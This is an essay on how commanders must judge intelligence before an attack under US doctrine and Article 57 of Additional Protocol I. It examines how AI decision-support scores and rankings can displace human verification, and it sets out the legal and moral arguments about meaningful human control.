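# The duty to judge intelligence before an attack, and how automated recommendations can displace it

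## How intelligence becomes an attack, and who decides

Suppose an officer on night duty in an operations centre opens an entry on her screen. It shows a walled building at the edge of a town, its coordinates, the label "weapons store" and a score of 87 out of 100. Software assembled the entry from satellite images, intercepted calls and older records. She can approve or refuse the building as a target, and she has eleven more entries to review.

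Anyone who orders or approves an attack has a legal and moral duty to judge whether the intelligence shows a lawful target. Commanders have always relied on analysts for that intelligence, and analysts rely on sensors, informants and files. Software now does much of the sorting and produces a score, a ranked list or a recommendation. The officer who approves the result may have judged the intelligence herself, or she may have passed along a conclusion reached by someone else or by no person at all. Her approval looks the same in each case, so one also has to know what happened to the result before it reached her, who else could have stopped it, and what information she had when she decided.

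### The stages, and who can stop a target at each

Armed forces use the term targeting for the process of selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The United States has published its version in detail in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The manual divides the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. Staffs may work on several phases at once. Commanders must follow the manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

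Collection and analysis come first. Analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, such as an air defence network with its radars, missile sites, airfields and fuel, and work out which parts matter most and which are easiest to damage. Where they lack information, they request more. When a particular building, vehicle or person seems to qualify, an analyst proposes it as a target, a step called nomination, and opens an electronic folder for the images, coordinates, reasoning and legal notes. (The American manual also uses "nomination" for a later step, when a command puts a checked target forward for attack in a given period.) An analyst who is unpersuaded can stop the process here by not nominating the target or by asking for another look, which is easier than refusing later. Schools, hospitals, religious sites and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list, and a commander who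 wants to attack one of them must first request its removal from the list.

Vetting then checks whether the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional, because the agencies would have less time for risky targets if they had to vet every one. The commander starts the vetting and intelligence agencies support it, for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both military and civilian uses. The agencies tell the commander how uncertain the target is, but the purpose is "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". They cannot stop an attack at this point, and doctrine allows the commander to proceed even if they report serious doubts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), a more detailed manual on developing targets, also sets a timeframe for "expedited" vetting. When that manual became public,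 Aftergood (2016) drew attention to a warning its drafters had put in bold type, that a failure of due diligence can, in extreme cases, harm the United States and its allies strategically.

At validation, a board or similar body asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack on it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may use its weapons. The board can keep a target off the approved lists. Legal review happens at this stage and applies three rules. A force may attack only military targets. It may not attack one if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It must also take precautions, which include checking that the target is what it seems and calling off the attack if it is not. A military lawyer must be available at every level of command to advise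 on all of this, but a lawyer who objects has to persuade the commander.

Staff also estimate the civilian harm that each weapon would cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the decision to strike must not rest solely on this estimate or on any mechanistic or numeric process. If the expected harm exceeds the limits set for the theatre of war, the case goes to the secretary of defence or the president, either of whom can refuse.

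The parts of the force propose targets they want to engage in a given period, staff merge these into one ranked draft list, and the commander approves, rejects or changes it. He works from summaries, because specialists condense each folder into a brief and planners then brief the plan as a whole. Intelligence agencies should get a second chance to raise concerns, especially if much time has passed since validation. But commanders also face some pressure to keep targets on the list, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff remind them that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective. Commanders can approve condensed work in bulk without artificial intelligence, so a fair comparison with software should start from this practice and not assume that they read every intercept.

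During the strike, the power to stop the attack moves down to the crew and the headquarters controlling it, who keep checking the target's identification. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack, regardless of who approved it. The unit's planners can also see the reasoning behind the target's nomination, so they need not work from coordinates alone.

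Damage assessment comes too late to change the attack it examines, but it can prevent the next one. Analysts report whether the weapon hit, what it did to the target and what else it damaged, and they may recommend a second strike. A first quick look is generally not enough to support that recommendation, except after a confirmed miss. The reports go back into shared databases, partly through automatic updates, and later analysts draw on them, so a wrong assessment can become evidence for a later target nomination.

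### Planned and sudden targets, buildings and people

This sequence best fits deliberate targeting, in which staff know that the target exists and plan the attack in advance, either for a set time or to have it ready on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, including both unexpected targets and known ones that were not included in the day's list. The distinction depends on timing, regardless of the kind of target. On-call targets involve both processes because staff plan the attack deliberately and usually execute it dynamically.

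In dynamic targeting, the stages are compressed into six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation and the legal check are part of the fourth step, and staff may do them in parallel with the earlier ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence as in deliberate targeting but accept less detail. The target is ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find and attack the target itself, after a much shorter approval process. For a few time-sensitive targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction or a long-sought enemy leader, the commander may accept a higher risk in advance. As a result, fewer people can reject an attack, and they have less time to find a reason to do so.

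The kind of target also matters because intelligence about a building and intelligence about a person tend to fail differently. American targeting databases once held only facilities but now also cover individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual targets. NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group of people against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The United States entered a reservation to this definition because its own covers only an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary.

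Buildings don't move, so the main danger is that the intelligence about them is out of date. Troops who took up position in a school may leave it, and the school may then no longer be a lawful target, even though its recorded coordinates are still right. A person moves, may share a name or a telephone with somebody else, and has a function that photographs rarely show. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection only until they stop, so even a correct identification can go out of date. Software often has to infer whether a person is a target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes how a system can indicate someone as a potential target because data on his daily habits correlate with data on other suspects. The correlation is evidence that he resembles them, and somebody still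 has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that ranks, scores or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun place the two at different points in the targeting process. The autonomous weapon acts only during the strike, where it carries out a decision that people made earlier in general terms, for instance about the type of target it may hit. Militaries can use decision support during the strike and at nearly every other stage, including to nominate and rank targets, map infrastructure to estimate civilian harm, track a person's whereabouts, and assess the damage. One American company has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition. Setting the overall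 objectives was the only stage where Blanchard and Bruun thought, in mid-2025, that such software was still more an aspiration than a practice.

Neither kind of system has to involve artificial intelligence. Some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that armed forces have used rule-based decision support for decades, including simple formulas that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a formula always gives the same answer for the same input, and anyone can check it. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large volumes of data, and it is often hard to trace how they reach their outputs.

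Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake (a false positive), no one is harmed until a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard only if she assesses the output rather than approving whatever appears.

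In manual mode, the operator of the American Patriot air defence missile decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it independently. The hardware is the same in both modes, and Blanchard and Bruun infer that a system's category has to depend on how it is used. One could also argue that manual mode is close to auto-fire when the operator has only a few seconds to decide and no other source of information.

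Decision support covers quite different products. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Its example of the former is MetaConstellation, a product of the company Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. According to Palantir, it can also alert users automatically when the data meet conditions they have set. Such an alert draws attention to something without proposing it as a target, as a nomination would. But if the conditions amount to a description of a target, the alert is in effect a nomination.

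Software can also shape a decision without recommending anything. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a ranking influences which potential targets the user sees. The officer in the operations centre sees twelve entries and will probably never learn what the software ranked thirteenth or why.

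For reasons like these, Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support". The word implies that the software strengthens the human role, but they see many instances where it appears to weaken it. They draw their cases from the American Project Maven, the war in Ukraine and Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems. Still, there is a serious case for the software. Modern sensors collect more than any staff can read, so without machine filtering, often nobody would look at most of the material. Officers who are relieved of that reading may also have more attention left for the hard part.

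### What it takes to exercise discretion

Discretion means that the decision-maker weighs the information herself and has real power to refuse or to ask for more. The formal right to decide is the easiest part to provide. She also needs the evidence, an understanding of it, time, and the freedom to refuse without being penalized.

So far the officer has only a conclusion. To judge it, she needs the evidence behind it, including the images and their dates, the intercepts, and any evidence against it. She doesn't have to repeat the collection; a file she can examine and question is enough. If she receives a score without that file, she can't check it against the evidence.

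The material is of little use to her if she cannot tell what it means. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a system that pulls in weather data automatically. Its user may not know the data's weaknesses, or whether a forecaster ever looked at them, and a commander may then take a risk based on expired figures. They conclude that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking". The number 87 poses a worse version of the same problem. She would need to know whether it is a probability at all, and which sources the software never consulted.

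Dynamic targeting visibly reduces the time available to judge intelligence. Analysts who find a gap can ask for more collection when the target is not time-sensitive, but may not have that option when it is. A long queue of planned targets also reduces the time for each judgment, though less noticeably. Reviewing twelve targets in an hour leaves five minutes for each, which may be enough for an isolated radar but far too little for a house on a crowded street.

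A commander can formally approve, reject or modify a target, but she is less free to refuse if she must justify refusals in writing and not approvals, or if her superiors measure output by the number of targets approved. She may also believe that vetting has already settled the facts, while the people earlier in the chain believe that she will check them. In that case, neither sees a reason to stop the target, although both have the authority to do so.

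Following the recommendation does not in itself mean that an officer has given up her discretion. She may agree with it after reviewing the intelligence herself. She may also have good evidence of how the software performs on similar buildings in similar towns, conclude that its record is better than her own assessment would be, and defer for that reason. In that case she is judging the software rather than the building, and whether this satisfies the duty is among the main disputes in the field. Her position is weaker when something in the folder contradicts the score, because a track record for such entries in general does not resolve a contradiction about this building.

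## What the law of war requires before an attack

The main written rules on judging intelligence before an attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers international armed conflicts. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. Articles 50 and 52 define civilians and civilian objects and contain rules for cases of doubt. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but they are bound by many of the same rules under customary law, which grows out of practice that states accept as legally binding.

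The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, published a study of the customary rules in 2005. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists the rules in that study that match Article 57. The study is evidence of the law but is not itself binding. Still, lawyers who disagree about autonomous weapons agree that the main duties are customary. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the duty to verify targets as customary, and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, says the same of all of Article 57(2). The American defence department's manual has a section on the obligation to verify, and Israel's Supreme Court has required thoroughly verified information before an attack on a civilian accused of taking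 part in hostilities. According to the ICRC, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in conflicts with armed groups. The least settled question is whether custom includes the treaty's presumption of civilian status.

### Constant care, verification and the duty to cancel

Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. "Operations" is broader than "attacks" and, according to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, includes any movement, manoeuvre or other activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Jensen cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, whose experts agreed unanimously that the duty never lapses and that everyone involved in an operation shares it. He concludes that armed forces must consider it when they design autonomous systems as well as when they use them. The same reasoning would cover the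 staff who decide which databases a targeting program draws on and how often to update them, long before a particular target exists. But the requirement of "constant care" is too general to establish how often they must update the databases.

More specifically, Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the target is a military objective, that it is neither civilian nor specially protected, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids attacking it. Sari finds the order of the wording illogical because the treaty defines civilians and civilian objects by what they are not. He recommends first establishing that the person or object is a lawful target, then checking that nothing else prohibits the attack. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite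 military advantage.

The duty concerns the specific target a force is about to hit. Sari notes that an attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the target in the sights is the one the staff checked. He calls the last task individuation.

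The treaty does not list the steps these tasks involve, so national manuals supply some of them. Denmark's manual calls for several kinds of intelligence, preferably independent of each other. The American manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among its precautions. Independence is easily lost when software merges sources, because three databases may all contain copies of the same old report. Completing the procedure also does not guarantee that a target is lawful. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who observed that a single source may satisfy a force's formal test of positive identification without showing whether the target is lawful.

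When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only the higher levels of command could realistically carry these obligations. Most states have since rejected that view. Under the British manual, anyone with any discretion in how an attack is carried out is responsible, from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. An officer with the power to refuse a target therefore has this duty whether or not she uses that power.

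The duty to verify targets also continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not satisfy this duty, and the British manual requires constant review of target lists.

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Jensen points out that some weapons cannot be recalled after firing, so for those the duty ends at launch. He would require autonomous systems to be able to stop an attack in response to information from outside or from their own sensors. The duty depends on somebody noticing the new information. An officer who opens no target folders will rarely find anything that obliges her to cancel, so the duty cannot make up for a failure to verify.

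### What "feasible" means, and who the reasonable commander is

An early draft of the Protocol would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. Britain called this unrealistic, and Belgium argued that a duty to take precautions could only require proper means, not a result. The conference settled on "everything feasible". An attacker who has checked properly may therefore hit civilians without breaching the duty to verify, and one who has not checked may breach it even if the target turns out to be lawful.

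Precautions are feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The military considerations include the risk to troops who would have to collect more information and competing demands for scarce surveillance aircraft. The standard is therefore higher for forces with greater means. Sari describes it as requiring the most effective means reasonably available to obtain the most reliable information possible. A commander who ignores accurate software that is reasonably available may therefore be failing in the duty. The ICRC reports a related argument that decision support can help forces comply by analysing more of the relevant information, more quickly.

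Time is harder to assess because a force can create its own shortage of it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party cannot deliberately shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse. When the US Department of Defense announced its revised manual in 2023, it stressed that the law lets commanders decide "at the speed of relevance", on a good-faith assessment of the information they have. Each position is plausible for some targets. If a missile launcher is about to fire, the enemy has set the deadline. But if an officer must hurry through planned targets because her headquarters wants twelve an hour, more time was feasible for the force, even if it wasn't for her. That judgment is harder if the force claims it will lose the war unless it keeps up that pace, because military considerations count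 towards what is feasible.

The legal test is what a reasonable and competent commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on their assessment of information "from all sources". International judges have used a similar test, asking whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was serving a military purpose. Information the commander has not seen can still be reasonably available, and a photograph in an unopened folder on her screen almost certainly is.

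One weakness of the competent-commander standard is that it depends partly on what commanders usually do. If armed forces come to approve software recommendations in bulk, approving one without reading it may start to look like ordinary professional behaviour. The duty to do "everything feasible" limits this somewhat, because a commander who follows common practice may still have skipped a step that was easy to take.

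### Doubt, and how certain a commander must be

Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. Article 52(3) requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used for military action. Because this presumption covers only such objects, the officer has to know what sort of building she is looking at. If it was built as a house, the presumption applies. Labelling it a "weapons store" does not remove the presumption, because somebody still has to establish whether the house has become one.

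The United States long denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, quotes the earlier American manual, under which "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law. The Department of Defense had worried that a presumption would increase the danger to civilians and weaken respect for the law. It reversed its position in July 2023. Under the new text, which the series also quotes, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The text describes this presumption as a starting point for the commander's good-faith judgment, and a footnote qualifies it.

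The revision brings the American position closer to the treaty but does not specify how much information is needed to overcome the presumption. A military lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute objected that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that he could not properly tell a commander to presume civilian status without also telling him how much certainty would be enough. All the practitioners he had spoken to disliked the change. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise considered the new interpretation significant and its implementation confusing.

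Other authorities have tried to say how much certainty an attacker needs. Sari collects their answers, which are far apart:

| Authority | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
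| United States | An honest belief in good faith, and not mere speculation |

If the officer's score of 87 really were a probability of 87 per cent, it would easily meet the Norwegian standard but fail the ICRC commentary's. Lawyers could argue either way under the other standards. Many writers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unworkable, since intelligence in war is rarely complete and insurgents deliberately hide among civilians. But a standard that required a probability of just over 50 per cent would permit attacks on many houses with no military use.

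Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against a single threshold because the certainty required varies with the military advantage at stake and the harm that a misidentification would cause. An 87 per cent chance that the identification is correct might justify firing at a launcher that seems to be preparing to hit a town, but it would not justify bombing a storehouse in a crowded street if the storehouse will still be there tomorrow and another day's surveillance could settle the matter. Sari agrees that the standard has to be dynamic. This approach seems closest to how careful people act under uncertainty, but it is difficult to check afterwards, and a commander who overrates the advantage will also accept too much doubt. It also conflicts with software that uses one fixed threshold for every target, so staff would have to adjust the threshold to the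 case or sometimes ask for more evidence than the software requires.

### Whether a person has to do the judging

None of these rules explicitly requires a human to do the verifying. Suppose testers checked several hundred buildings that the officer's software had labelled in similar towns and found nearly all the labels correct. She knows this and approves the entry in a few seconds without opening the folder, and the building is in fact a weapons store. Lawyers disagree about whether she has complied with Article 57.

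Jensen argues that the text of Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. He writes about autonomous weapons, including cyber weapons, and would hold them to the "best application possible" of the law, not just the best that humans can manage. States have not agreed that the law requires human control over each decision. Greece and Germany have supported some degree of such control, while the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2019 that manual operation has no value in itself and that human control is useful only as a means of complying with the law. Jensen also relies on the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law focuses on human decision-makers because of its history, and that this focus could change with the technology.

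Jensen's account raises two objections. The first comes from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that anyone can train software on the rules of targeting, because training needs precise labels and the rules are vague by design. Jensen treats this as a technical problem. He accepts that machines lacked humanlike judgment when he wrote, and insists that no state may field a system that cannot apply the rules, but he sees no legal reason why a machine could never apply them. The second objection is that nobody will be accountable. Jensen replies that "those who plan or decide" includes commanders at every level, and he borrows Ekelhof's example of a routine attack, in which a pilot in bad weather bombs a target he cannot see. The pilot has collected no intelligence and done no legal analysis, and he trusts the aircraft's computer and the people who approved the target.

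Under Jensen's reasoning, the officer's failure to look is not in itself a breach. The law is satisfied if the system carried out the required analysis at least as well as a competent person would have. But his argument depends on two conditions that her case may not meet. The pilot could rely on a targeting cell that included a lawyer, whereas she may be the first person to consider this building. Jensen's main safeguard is also the legal review that states must conduct before they field a new weapon. Sari distinguishes decision support from weapons because it applies no force itself, so her software may never go through such a review. A test of how accurately it labels buildings would cover much less than the analysis in Article 57, which includes special protection and the harm to people nearby.

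Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the software that Jensen leaves aside. Using Israel's reported systems as their case study, they argue that such software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias make this worse. They therefore reject the common belief that decision support is harmless because it only assists a person. Dorsey's *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) describes human reasoning as central to compliance with the law. It focuses on proportionality, the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage, which she considers a contextual judgment that reliance on computational models may displace.

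The ICRC takes a stricter view. It accepts that machines can do technical tasks but maintains that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. It has also applied this to decision-support systems, asking that they be designed and used in ways that enable combatants to make the judgments the law requires.

These writers argue that the officer's approval looks like a human decision but has little of its substance. In their view, accurate software doesn't fix this, because she still hasn't judged whether the attack is lawful. The argument is strong for proportionality, since correctly labelling a weapons store provides no information about the family next door, and there is no formula for how many of their lives its destruction is worth. The argument is weaker for questions of fact. If a machine recognises a type of radar more reliably than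 any analyst, a rule that requires relying on the analyst will sometimes lead to civilian deaths, and its defenders have to explain why a treaty meant to protect civilians should require that.

Sari's paper offers a way between these positions, although it too concerns autonomous weapons. He rejects the ICRC's view that all the legal assessments must happen before someone activates such a weapon, because nobody can finish verifying a target before there is a specific one. If only humans may verify targets, it would follow that weapons which choose their own targets are always unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would instead ask, for each part of verification, whether a machine can perform it to the standard the law sets for people.

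Sari applies this to two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area, compares any radar emission with a library of hostile signatures, and dives onto a match. People have decided in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the machine recognises them by their emissions, the feature that defines the category. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets visually. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for artillery and air-defence vehicles and picks among them. It would rely on learned visual features as proxies for what matters in law, so its reliability would depend on how closely the two correspond. The evidence is even less direct when software labels a building a weapons store, because it may infer this from lorries, guards and telephone calls rather than from any weapon.

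An opponent can object that the treaty uses the word "doubt", which only a mind can have. Sari answers that a system gives effect to the presumption just as well if it holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. That is a good answer for doubts that a system can register, but it does not help if the system has no data on the fact that should have raised the doubt. If the building became a clinic last month and the databases have no record of it, the confidence score may stay as high as before.

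Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification for people, but he derives a duty to involve them from the word "feasible". Other things being equal, human operators must take part if they can do some of the verifying and reach a higher level of confidence than the machine. A force may delegate all four tasks to a system only if it can verify targets beyond the required threshold of doubt and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. He has in mind cases where waiting for a person would lose most of the military advantage.

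This suggests that in most circumstances the officer would have breached the duty. Opening the folder would have taken her a few minutes, and the weapons store was not about to be moved. Being right about the building does not excuse her, because the duty concerns conduct. She could defend herself by showing that her review would have added nothing, for example because reviewers in the tests had overruled correct labels as often as wrong ones. That is a serious defence, but it requires experimental evidence about how people and software perform together. Even if it succeeded, it would cover only the identity of the building. Somebody would still have to estimate the civilian harm, and Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems cannot make the proportionality judgment. A recent photograph of families moving in would make her position much worse. *Applying Precautions in Target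 Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) applies the verification duty directly to decision support, using Israel's systems as its example.

These rules focus on the people who plan and decide on attacks, but the error often happens earlier. Lubin's *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (2022) begins with an Israeli air strike in November 2019 that killed a family of eight in Deir al-Balah, Gaza. The army had listed the site as militant infrastructure and never reviewed the listing. According to the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, nobody checked at any stage whether civilians were there, and a family of herders had been living in the site's shacks for some time. Officials called the strike an innocent mistake. Lubin objects that armed forces too readily treat unintentional errors as unavoidable, and that victims are left with no way to claim compensation.

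He blames a gap in the law. Article 57, which some states dispute, contains few if any concrete obligations about how a state must organise its intelligence work. He proposes a new duty of care, under which a state would be liable for civilian harm if its intelligence service fell below the standard of a "reasonable intelligence agency". The test would examine how well the agency verified, debated and documented its conclusions. States would not be liable for errors caused by unavoidable limits on money, staff or sources. The gap may be somewhat narrower than he suggests. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia thought that a commander must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system, and the national manuals supply some of the detail the treaty lacks. But neither the committee's view nor the manuals give a family like the one in Deir al-Balah a claim for compensation.

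Lubin's proposal would produce no liability in the officer's case, because no civilian was harmed. If the label had been wrong and a family had died, the inquiry would examine whether the agency behind the score had tested the software on buildings of this kind, kept the records current, and preserved the evidence for the label. A state that had done all this might escape liability for a rare error, but it would have to pay if it had left an old listing in the database, even if a court found that the officer had acted reasonably on the information she was given. Compensation from the state would not settle whether she should have opened the folder.

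## Moral arguments for and against leaving the judgment to a person

Even if the law allowed the officer to approve the weapons store without opening its folder, she might still be wrong to do so. Philosophers have offered several reasons for leaving the judgment to a person, and one strong reason for sometimes leaving it to a machine. Most of them wrote about autonomous weapons, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to decision support.

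### Due care

Just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight, long permitted attacks that would foreseeably kill civilians, provided the attacker did not intend the deaths and they were not disproportionate to the target's value. The philosopher Michael Walzer (2020) finds this too permissive. In *Proportionality and Responsibility*, he gives the example of a German tank factory in a working-class district during the Second World War. Stopping tank production mattered so much that Allied planners could have called almost any number of deaths among nearby residents proportionate.

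Since 1977 Walzer has argued that attackers must also intend that civilians not die, and must act to limit civilian deaths even if this requires some sacrifice. Because the attackers create the danger, they owe some effort to the people they expose to it. One of his examples is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who shouted a warning before throwing bombs into cellars where French civilians might be hiding. He took a risk by doing this, since any German soldiers inside could have come out shooting.

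Walzer doesn't specify how much risk soldiers must take, and he accepts that extra risk must not endanger the mission. But he thinks it is sometimes clear that they have done too little. American forces in Vietnam warned civilians to leave certain areas and then treated those areas as open to attack. Many people stayed because they were old or sick, or had nowhere to go. The warning was worth giving, but somebody still had to find out how many civilians remained.

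How much soldiers must risk is disputed. According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the dominant view in the tradition is that they must, up to a point, accept a greater risk to themselves than the one they would otherwise impose on civilians. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, set out the rival positions. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put soldiers' safety first, Walzer and Avishai Margalit give priority to civilians of any nationality, and David Luban counts all lives equally. The officer mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because reading a folder takes her a few minutes and exposes no soldier to fire unless troops are waiting for the strike.

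A defender of the software can reply that taking care means reducing deaths, and that an institution can do this in advance. If a force has paid for thorough tests, and the software detects signs of civilian life that tired officers miss, then using it is the positive measure Walzer asks for. The officer's own look at the photographs may add nothing. This seems right as far as it goes, but the officer is then relying on other people's care, and she needs some reason to believe they took it. Walzer also expects soldiers to make some effort to find out how many civilians are at risk, and a list that gives only a label and a score doesn't tell them that.

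### Respect for the person killed

Another argument concerns what an attacker owes the target. Deliberately killing a man requires a reason that applies to him, and someone who understands what his death means should consider that reason first. Software can't understand this, so a person must make the judgment. The legal scholar Christof Heyns added that someone facing a machine has no chance, however slim, of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Renic and Schwarz build on his argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They argue that the offence to dignity lies in how the target was selected, since a bomb does the same thing to a body whoever chose the target.

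This argument counts against careless approval as well as autonomous weapons. If the officer approves a man as a target because his score is high, nobody has considered the reason for killing him, even though a person authorised the strike.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. They ask whether the usual objections also apply to long-distance weapons that people guide. An artillery crew may shell a position without considering any individual there. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point about "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers choose targets by location rather than by who is there. Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic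 Reason* that such soldiers still understand what it is to kill a human being and can take responsibility for it.

That answer may concede too much. If a general understanding of killing is enough for the artillery crew, it should be enough for an officer who approves a list knowing that people will die. But if respect requires considering each person killed individually, much ordinary warfare is wrong, since soldiers are allowed to attack uniformed enemies simply because they belong to the other side. A narrower requirement is easier to defend. When no uniform identifies a person as an enemy fighter, someone should consider whether he really is one. Renic and Schwarz come close to this view when they say the problem is worst in counterterrorism and urban fighting, where software may categorize a person using data he has never seen and cannot contest.

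Even so, a man whom the system would have spared gains nothing from having a person consider his case and get it wrong. Respect is a reason to look at the evidence about him, but it is hard to see how it could justify a method that kills more people by mistake.

### Answerability and meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use "meaningful human control" for the principle that people should control, and so be morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that neither policymakers nor designers had a detailed theory of what the term meant. They proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and said the same ideas apply to automated decisions based on machine learning. A person's presence alone satisfies neither condition, because she may lack the information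 or the options to influence what matters.

Tracking means that the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to the relevant facts and to human moral reasons. For the facts, they adapt Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the claim that children are present at a target, and M the method used to find out. M tracks P if two conditions hold:

- if P were true, M would indicate that children are present;
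- if P were false, M would not indicate this.

These conditions concern what would happen if the facts were different, so a run of correct answers doesn't prove that a method meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error. Someone then noticed that it was responding to snow in the background, so a husky in the snow would have fooled it. The officer's software might likewise identify weapons stores in the test towns by the lorries outside at night, and then mislabel a bakery that has lorries outside at night too. Tracking also requires the system to respond to reasons. If the presence of children is a reason for the officer to cancel, the system must alert her in time and let her cancel. No method is perfect, so people have to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

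Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that the software confuses bakeries with weapons stores but assume that officers will handle such cases. The officers accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the software. No one person has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

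Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing not only provides somebody to blame but also ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm beforehand. This is a good answer to the objection that saving lives matters more than having somebody to blame. But their theory also permits a good deal of deference, which is awkward for its critics and supporters alike. It does not require a human decision just before each attack. It also does not guarantee decent conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it.

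Under the theory, following a score does not excuse an officer who had a fair chance to learn how reliable it was. She is answerable for relying on it, just as a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is answerable for relying on the coin. If her superiors denied her that chance, blaming her would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next mistake.

### What systematic processing does to restraint

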